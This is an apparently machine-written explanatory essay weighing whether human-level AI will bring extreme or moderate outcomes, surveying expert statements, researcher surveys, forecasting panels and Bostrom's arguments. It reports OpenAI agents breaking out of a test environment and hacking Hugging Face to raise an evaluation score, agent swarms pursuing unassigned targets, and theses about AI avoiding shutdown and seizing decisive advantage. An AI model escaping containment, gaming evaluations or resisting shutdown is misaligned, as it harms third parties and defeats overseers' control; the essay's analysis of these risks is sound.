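# Will human-level AI produce extremely good or extremely bad outcomes rather than moderate ones?

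## What the question means and what prominent figures have said

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about what will happen once machines can do everything that human workers can do. Many people who build AI expect an extremely good or extremely bad outcome, such as the end of most diseases and poverty or the extinction of humanity. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect effects more like those of electricity or the internet, which were large but spread over decades and left people in charge. The theoretical case for extreme outcomes dates from the 2000s and comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It made front-page news in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and became a global political issue in the summer of 2026.

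The answer matters for policy. A government that sees a real chance of extinction can justify large sacrifices to slow AI down, while one that expects AI's effects to resemble those of electricity has more reason to spend on retraining and ordinary product safety.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and two senses of "extreme"

In the main surveys of AI researchers, human-level AI means high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. A superintelligence might not count as HLMI, because AI could surpass every physicist at physics before any robot could repair a roof.

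Companies set their own thresholds for human-level AI. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This is a lower bar than outperforming them across all such work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. People who argue about "human-level AI" may therefore mean quite different systems.

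The word "extreme" is ambiguous because an outcome can be extreme in size, meaning that it transforms how people live and work, or in value, meaning that it is wonderful or terrible. If machines took over all paid work, and people lived on a share of the proceeds and were about as content as they are today, the change would be enormous but neither very good nor very bad. AI could also barely alter the economy but help one group make a virus that kills everyone. That outcome would be terrible, even though economic statistics would have looked normal until then.

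The question is how good or bad the long-run results of human-level AI will be. Extreme outcomes include human extinction and a vast rise in human flourishing, and moderate outcomes fall between these extremes. Extremely bad outcomes include any existential catastrophe, which means either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

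### Three forecasts with the same average

The researcher surveys cut the scale of value into five categories, and each respondent spreads 100% across them. Three invented forecasts show why the whole spread matters:

| Forecast | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total on the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
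| Flat | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Two-peaked | 45% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 45% | 90% |

On a scale from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, each of these forecasts averages zero. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) rises from 0.8 to 2.0 to 3.7. Only the last forecast has two peaks, with most of its probability at the ends and little in the middle. Someone who makes the flat forecast has no idea what will happen, which is different from expecting an extreme outcome.

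A person's probability of disaster alone tells us little about the shape of their forecast. Someone who puts 20% on "extremely bad" may give every outcome the same probability, or may put the other 80% on "neutral". Group averages can also mislead. If half of a group is certain of an extremely good outcome and the other half is certain of an extremely bad one, the average forecast has two peaks even though no member's forecast does.

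### Warnings of the bad extreme

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signers call for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it was released, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who thought extinction was likely.

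Later, people began giving numerical estimates, usually called p(doom), insiders' shorthand for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hinton said 10–20% in August 2026, but added that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Amodei has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, Elon Musk about 20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Scribner notes that some of these people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition concluded that AI systems cannot yet cause humanity to lose control.

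The warnings grew sharper in September 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly backed him. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper with Amodei, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss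 of control "in the very near term".

Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high". He said this in one of a set of video testimonials described in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. In another testimonial, the OpenAI engineer Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe said it was anybody's guess whether people end up "either curing cancer or losing every job or maybe all dead".

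These are serious odds from people who work with the strongest models, but they cover only one end of the scale. Hubinger's and Nanda's figures leave up to 90% of the probability unassigned. Ceron Uribe's remark covers both extremes and a bad outcome in between, and comes closest to the flat forecast.

### Laboratory leaders on both extremes

Leaders of AI laboratories usually describe both extremes together. Amodei has done so at greatest length. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that most people underestimate both "just how radical the upside of AI could be" and how bad the risks could be. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, with improvements in health, mental health, poverty, peace and work. Its companion, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), covers the dangers. In it, Amodei calls powerful AI a rite of passage that will test humanity as a species, rejects the belief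 that doom is inevitable, and acknowledges that some or all of the risks may never materialize.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he gives two reasons for caution: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had assigned to them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would badly hurt the world economy that year, but it falls well short of "extremely bad" on the five-category scale. He fears something worse because of what still more powerful systems might do afterwards.

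In his latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes of AI's capacity for "great good *and* great ill". He denies that building AI is like rolling cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, and that the right choices can make it very small. He still opposes a pause. On his view, extremely bad outcomes are a real possibility but people can make them less likely, so any estimate of p(doom) is partly a forecast of how people will act.

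Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved in the same direction, though he started out more optimistic. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and predicted that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He also predicted that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". The essay illustrates the two senses of "extreme", because Altman expected an immense change in capability to arrive in steps small enough for people to get used to. He made the good outcome conditional on society first solving alignment and then spreading access to superintelligence widely.

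After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In November he named two ways AI could go "really wrong": people lose control to the machines, or one person, company or country gains far too much power (TechRadar, *'We can't get it back'*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of that month, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and loosen those limits as safeguards improve. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that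 they do not specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

Employees of AI companies have expressed this view as well as executives. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026); Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,200. The signers write that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" and that its capabilities might also advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. In the personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google starts from a much milder premise, writing that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, society should be intentional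 about introducing it. Signing the statement therefore does not commit anyone to a forecast in which very good and very bad outcomes are each more likely than moderate ones. Neither does using the phrase "great good and great ill", which names possibilities without indicating how likely they are.

### The accelerationist case for the good extreme

Altman and Amodei say that extremely good outcomes depend on certain conditions, most of which accelerationists drop. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that intelligence has driven nearly every improvement in human life and that AI will make it much more available. Every child could have an AI tutor and every scientist an AI assistant, and the gains would compound. He argues that AI will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will, because it is code that people own and run, and it did not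 evolve the drive to survive and dominate that animals have. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, he adds a moral argument for speed, which is that delaying AI causes deaths it would have prevented.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of a chip company, helped start the movement called effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He argues from thermodynamics that physics favors systems that capture and use more energy, that life and civilization are such systems, and that AI is the next step in their growth. He also thinks central control of AI is the greater danger, because it would give a few people power over everyone else. Altman now includes this concentration of power in his own list of dangers.

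Andreessen's reassurance depends on the premise that only evolution can produce goals that nobody chose. The July attack is evidence against that premise, because the agents hacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a score, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The attack does not show that such agents would ever want to kill anyone, but "people own the code" is no longer a sufficient answer. Even if the universe favors energy use, as Verdon assumes, that gives no evident reason to expect humans to be the ones using the energy.

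### Those who reject doom

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and later left Meta to found AMI Labs, is the most prominent scientist to dismiss extremely bad outcomes. He told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), and he called Amodei "deluded". He blames the rogue-agent incidents on badly sealed test environments (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

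LeCun gave fuller reasons in Seoul on October 12, 2026, as Park (박, 2026) reported for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, and that it lacks the understanding of the physical world needed to control humanity. He added that developers can tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman ruler will appear overnight. Much of this concerns current systems and the speed of progress. Gradual progress gives people time to react, but these points don't settle what happens once AI gains the missing abilities, which LeCun's own company is trying to build.

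In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compared fear of hostile superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. His argument assumed that superintelligence was far off. It has weakened now that leading companies, as the *Pacing the Frontier* signers report, believe they could be close to automating AI research. In 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies stoke fear of extinction because they would like rules that burden their open-source competitors.

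At the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) gives the fullest account of the arguments, but it needs some caution because von Wendt disagrees with LeCun and Mitchell. In that account, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI is possible but trusted engineers to keep it docile, and considered the risk comparable to that of an asteroid strike. Mitchell argued that AI would stay below human level for a long time and that a truly intelligent system would understand what people really want.

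The two positions are nearly independent of each other. Mitchell's expectation about capability looks much weaker since an OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported in September 2026. LeCun's confidence in engineers is harder to defend now that engineers have failed to contain an agent, though he can answer that the failure was ordinary and had an ordinary fix.

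Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. A commenter on von Wendt's post copied these figures from the organizers' page, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) confirms the three-point swing that gave LeCun and Mitchell the win. The swing could easily be noise, because the voting system failed on the night and the organizers collected the second vote by email from an unknown number of people. The motion also covered only extremely bad outcomes, and a listener who put the risk at 2% could have voted either way.

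### The objection that talk of extremes serves the companies

Other critics are less concerned with the odds of extreme outcomes than with the effects of talking about them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded in March 2023 to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that AI already causes harm through worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and concentrated power, and that the companies deploying the systems are responsible. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, goes further and traces both the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction to one family of ideologies. *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, likewise treats AI boosters and doomers as holding two versions of the same view. On this account, a company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising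 it, and such warnings shift responsibility from the people now running the company to future machines.

Writers outside that circle have discussed parts of the case. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to go public.

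In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, responded to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He said governments and industry need to address misinformation and malicious use as well as the threat to human existence. There is some evidence that people can attend to both. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants who read about catastrophe worried more about it but no less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Legislators, who have limited time, may behave differently from survey participants, and the experiments did not test the charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests.

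### What public statements can show

Almost everyone quoted above has something at stake. The Washington Times (2025) noted Altman's large financial incentive when "The Gentle Singularity" appeared. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and LeCun's criticism of language models also supports his own firm's alternative. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of warning in public while their lobbyists fight regulation, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. That record is a reason to discount what a company's leaders say about wanting restraint, but there is less reason to discount the same view from Coxon, who gave up a job to express it. Anthropic's plan to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which The Jerusalem Post also reports, is harder to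 interpret, because share offerings normally list every conceivable danger.

Changes of mind are more informative than fixed positions. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and he names the developments that changed his view, which readers can check for themselves.

The speakers also don't form a representative sample of any group. Palisade Research, the AI safety nonprofit that gathered the September videos, was helping worried researchers reach the public, so the videos don't show how many of their colleagues are calm. Reporters seek out people with striking views, and people who expect AI to be good on balance, with some bad years, have little reason to publicize that view. Moderate views will therefore seem rarer in public debate than they are. Public statements can show that well-informed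 people take each extreme seriously, and they provide reasons that others can test. Measuring how common each view is requires asking a group chosen in advance the same question, with all five categories.

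## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

The research group AI Impacts has asked thousands of AI researchers the five-category question. Most assign some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but on average they assign more to the outcomes in between. Professional forecasters and the public have mostly answered different questions, about how much AI will matter, how many people it might kill, or whether its development is moving too fast.

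### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six top venues, offering $50 for taking part, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

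Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist" and say "how positive or negative" they expected its long-run effect on humanity to be. Only the end categories came with examples, which were rapid growth in human flourishing for the most positive and human extinction for the most negative. The 2022 averages below come from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) and the 2023 figures from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

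| Category | 2022 average | 2023 average | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Total on the two ends | 38% | 32% | |

"On balance good" was the largest category in the average forecast in both 2022 and 2023, and the forecast doesn't have two peaks. A flat forecast would put 40% on the two extreme categories combined. Researchers put slightly less than that on them in 2022 and clearly less in 2023. On the scale from +2 to −2, the variance of the average forecast was about 1.9 in 2022 and 1.6 in 2023, compared with 2.0 for a flat forecast and 3.7 for the two-peaked example.

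"On balance good" could describe a world slightly better than today's, or one that machines have transformed but that the respondent still wouldn't call extremely good. The middle 61% or 68% therefore shouldn't be read as support for the view that AI will resemble electricity. Other answers suggest that many researchers had large changes in mind. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within thirty years of HLMI.

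These answers are now three years old. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025, Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but they do not appear to be out yet. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The original survey is hard to find, and without its sample and wording the figure deserves little weight. It also concerns policy rather than the likelihood of extreme outcomes, since a researcher could favor a slowdown because of a 2% chance of extinction or because of job losses that seem nearly certain.

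### Uncertain individuals or confident people who disagree?

The 2023 answers show both doubt within individuals and disagreement between them.

Grace and colleagues report that most respondents were unsure, with 64% giving some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put at least 5% on "extremely bad". Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on "extremely good". But "some probability" can mean 1%, so we can't tell from the 64% how many people thought both extremes were more likely than moderate outcomes.

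Respondents also disagreed widely. The mean probability given to "extremely good" outcomes was 23% but the median was only 10%, because a minority gave very high figures. The same was true of "extremely bad" outcomes, with a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. The share of respondents who put at least 50% on "extremely bad" rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

The typical researcher therefore puts less probability on the extremes than the averages suggest, probably an amount between those in the centered and flat forecasts. The summary figures don't show how many respondents expect one extreme or the other and little in between, but AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers online, so anyone can count those respondents.

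### The critics and Grace's reply

Some researchers objected to the 2023 survey, which produced headlines about a 5% chance of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, disliked having to assume that HLMI will exist, and doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction specified no mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that Grace's team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Other critics pointed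 to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that regards AI as a possible existential threat.

Grace's reply in the AI Impacts FAQ is mostly about who took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Only about 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given those impacts little or no thought gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

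Seniority made little difference. According to AI Impacts, 56% of researchers with more than 10,000 citations gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Grace concedes some bias, because women were about a third less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

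This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried activists inflated the figures. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich and partly supports him, because if people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers are off-the-cuff guesses. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent, but argues that they still disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Dietterich's complaint about assuming HLMI matters less here, since the question is what will happen if human-level AI arrives.

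### Asking researchers what worries them most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London chose not to ask for probabilities, because they think such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how varied their concerns are. In June and July 2024 they emailed nearly 100,000 AI preprint authors and analyzed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

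Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", the term Narayanan and Kapoor use for their own view of AI.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding of the answers, cautions that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story" and notes that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. That category accounted for 4.0% of answers, superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0%, and loss of human agency for 1.0%. Even if no answer fell into more than one category, these three and the 3% for existential risk would total only about 10%.

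This finding is mostly consistent with the AI Impacts surveys. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and a flood of fake news a 90% chance could easily name fake news as the bigger worry. AI Impacts' respondents ranked concerns in a similar way. When Grace's team asked them about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. The London question also didn't mention human-level AI, so many people presumably had the systems of 2024 in mind.

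The London sample is larger but probably less representative. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses O'Donovan's team analyzed.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues that bears more directly on extremes. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Almost no scientists were indifferent. This does not necessarily support a two-peaked forecast, because high risks and high benefits can occur together, as when the same technology cures diseases and puts people out of work, and the result might then be good or bad on balance.

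### A panel on how much AI will matter

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate). In April and May 2026 it asked how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to rank technologies. The table gives the average probabilities from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with the last row calculated as the remainder.

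| AI's importance by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the epoch | Rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Anything less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

The institute reports an average level of 7.25 for the public, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Experts averaged 8.06 and superforecasters 7.89. Both of these averages had risen since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters' by about twice as much as the experts'.

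The comparison with electricity is thus the most popular single answer among people who follow AI closely, but experts also give a 35% chance to a bigger impact. These answers concern the size of AI's impact. To learn whether people expected it to be good or bad, the institute asked only about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years, and 58% of experts, 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a positive effect.

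The answers are also limited as evidence about human-level AI because they concern 2040. The institute asked separately about AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Most of the futures that experts imagined for 2040 therefore did not include human-level AI.

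### The panel on catastrophe

A month later the institute asked about disasters, and this time it specified how fast AI would progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to HLMI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period:

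| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts thus think human-level AI makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely this century, but that it probably won't happen. They think lesser harms are far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that two more of today's largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

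Mass death and existential catastrophe are different outcomes, so a 10% chance of the first doesn't imply a 10% chance of the second. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and a permanent tyranny could arise with far fewer deaths. The figures also cover only harms, because the institute left benefits for its next round. They therefore can't show whether experts expect an extremely good future or an ordinary one in the other 90% of cases.

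### The 2022 tournament and the effect of wording

The same institute had run a tournament on existential risks in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster in it put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with medians of 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general. These figures are lower than most in the AI Impacts surveys partly because they exclude disempowerment, cover only the period to 2100, and don't assume that HLMI arrives.

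In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. People who worried more about extinction were not clearly better or worse at forecasting, so the results don't show whose long-run estimates are more reliable.

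Forecasters have continued to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the software tasks, measured by how long a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The groups' medians ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organization METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did worse on mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem, but Axios reported that by September 2026 an OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems. These errors don't make the forecasters wrong about whether the results will be good or bad, but they do make forecasts that assume rapid progress more relevant than those that leave the pace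 open.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When researchers divided 100% among the five categories in 2023, they gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9%. When Grace's team asked only about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which should be less likely than the whole category, the averages were between 14% and 19%, depending on the phrasing. The medians differed less, at 5% for the whole category and either 5% or 10% for the narrower questions.

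The tournament's organizers found the largest effect when they tried two question formats on college graduates. One group gave percentages. The other first saw the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower.

Grace doubts that this undermines the researchers' answers. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. She also notes that the effect has been found only once and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. The latter point is fair, since an example about lightning could bias people's estimates downward.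 Still, a survey that asks for percentages can't reliably distinguish a 5% chance of extinction from a much smaller one. The 23% that researchers put on extremely good outcomes is less vulnerable to this problem, because it is too large to stand for "almost never".

### Polls of the public

Pollsters in 2026 mostly asked Americans what they wanted done about AI. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) adds that 64% thought AI was developing too fast,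 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly.

People could give any of these answers without believing that outcomes will be extreme. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without considering extinction. The polls are better evidence about politics, because they show that voters would support restraint whether or not they share the fears of people at AI laboratories.

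Surveys can show that a worry is common among experts and that most of those who hold it are unsure, but they can't establish that it is correct, because nobody has a track record of forecasting what happens after machines become more capable than people. Thousands of similar answers also aren't thousands of separate pieces of evidence, since many respondents probably got their views from the same few arguments.

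## Theoretical arguments for extreme outcomes and for outcomes in between

The best-known argument for extreme outcomes has three steps. First, AI becomes good enough at AI research to set off an intelligence explosion. Second, the resulting systems are so much more capable than people that the systems' aims determine what happens. Third, those aims either include human welfare or they don't, so the outcome is either extremely good or extremely bad.

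Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Some of the remaining 49% is also extreme, since AI could cause a catastrophe without an explosion, for instance by helping someone make a virus. Still, a person can find every step convincing and give extreme outcomes a probability well below the 90% they had in the two-peaked example.

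### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, he reasoned, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

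How fast an AI system improves depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving it (optimization power) and how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). Once AI does most of the research, the effort grows with the AI's own intelligence. If improvements stay equally hard to find, intelligence grows exponentially, and if they get easier, it grows even faster. But if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, progress continues at a steady pace because the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort. Automating research therefore leads to an intelligence explosion only if the remaining improvements don't get harder too quickly.

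An intelligence explosion wouldn't put one system in charge if its rivals kept up. The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovations usually come from many places and spread, which would make it harder for one system to pull far ahead.

### Bostrom on both ends

Bostrom gives two reasons why a superintelligence might be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a system benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. If an intelligence explosion is fast, the leading project's AI could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage,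 which is enough power to shape the world's future without effective opposition. An AI with good aims could use the same power to end disease and poverty, so such an advantage could lead to an extremely good outcome or an extremely bad one.

Early in the book, Bostrom writes that his outlook is "more polarized" than that of the experts he had surveyed, and that he thinks an extremely good or bad outcome is "somewhat more likely" than a balanced one. This answers the question directly, but it is a mild claim, since someone who put a 60% probability on the two extremes combined could say the same. A year later he told The Register (2015) that both extremes "are on the table", which means only that both are possible.

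Bostrom's later work considers what would follow from each extreme. *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that everything goes well and asks what would give people's lives meaning once machines could do everything better. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that everyone now alive will die without it, so a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting for a chance at a far longer life. This comparison assumes that the outcome will probably be either very good or very bad, so it gives no new reason to expect that.

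### Yudkowsky and Soares on the bad end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, share many of Bostrom's premises but expect only the bad end. The argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

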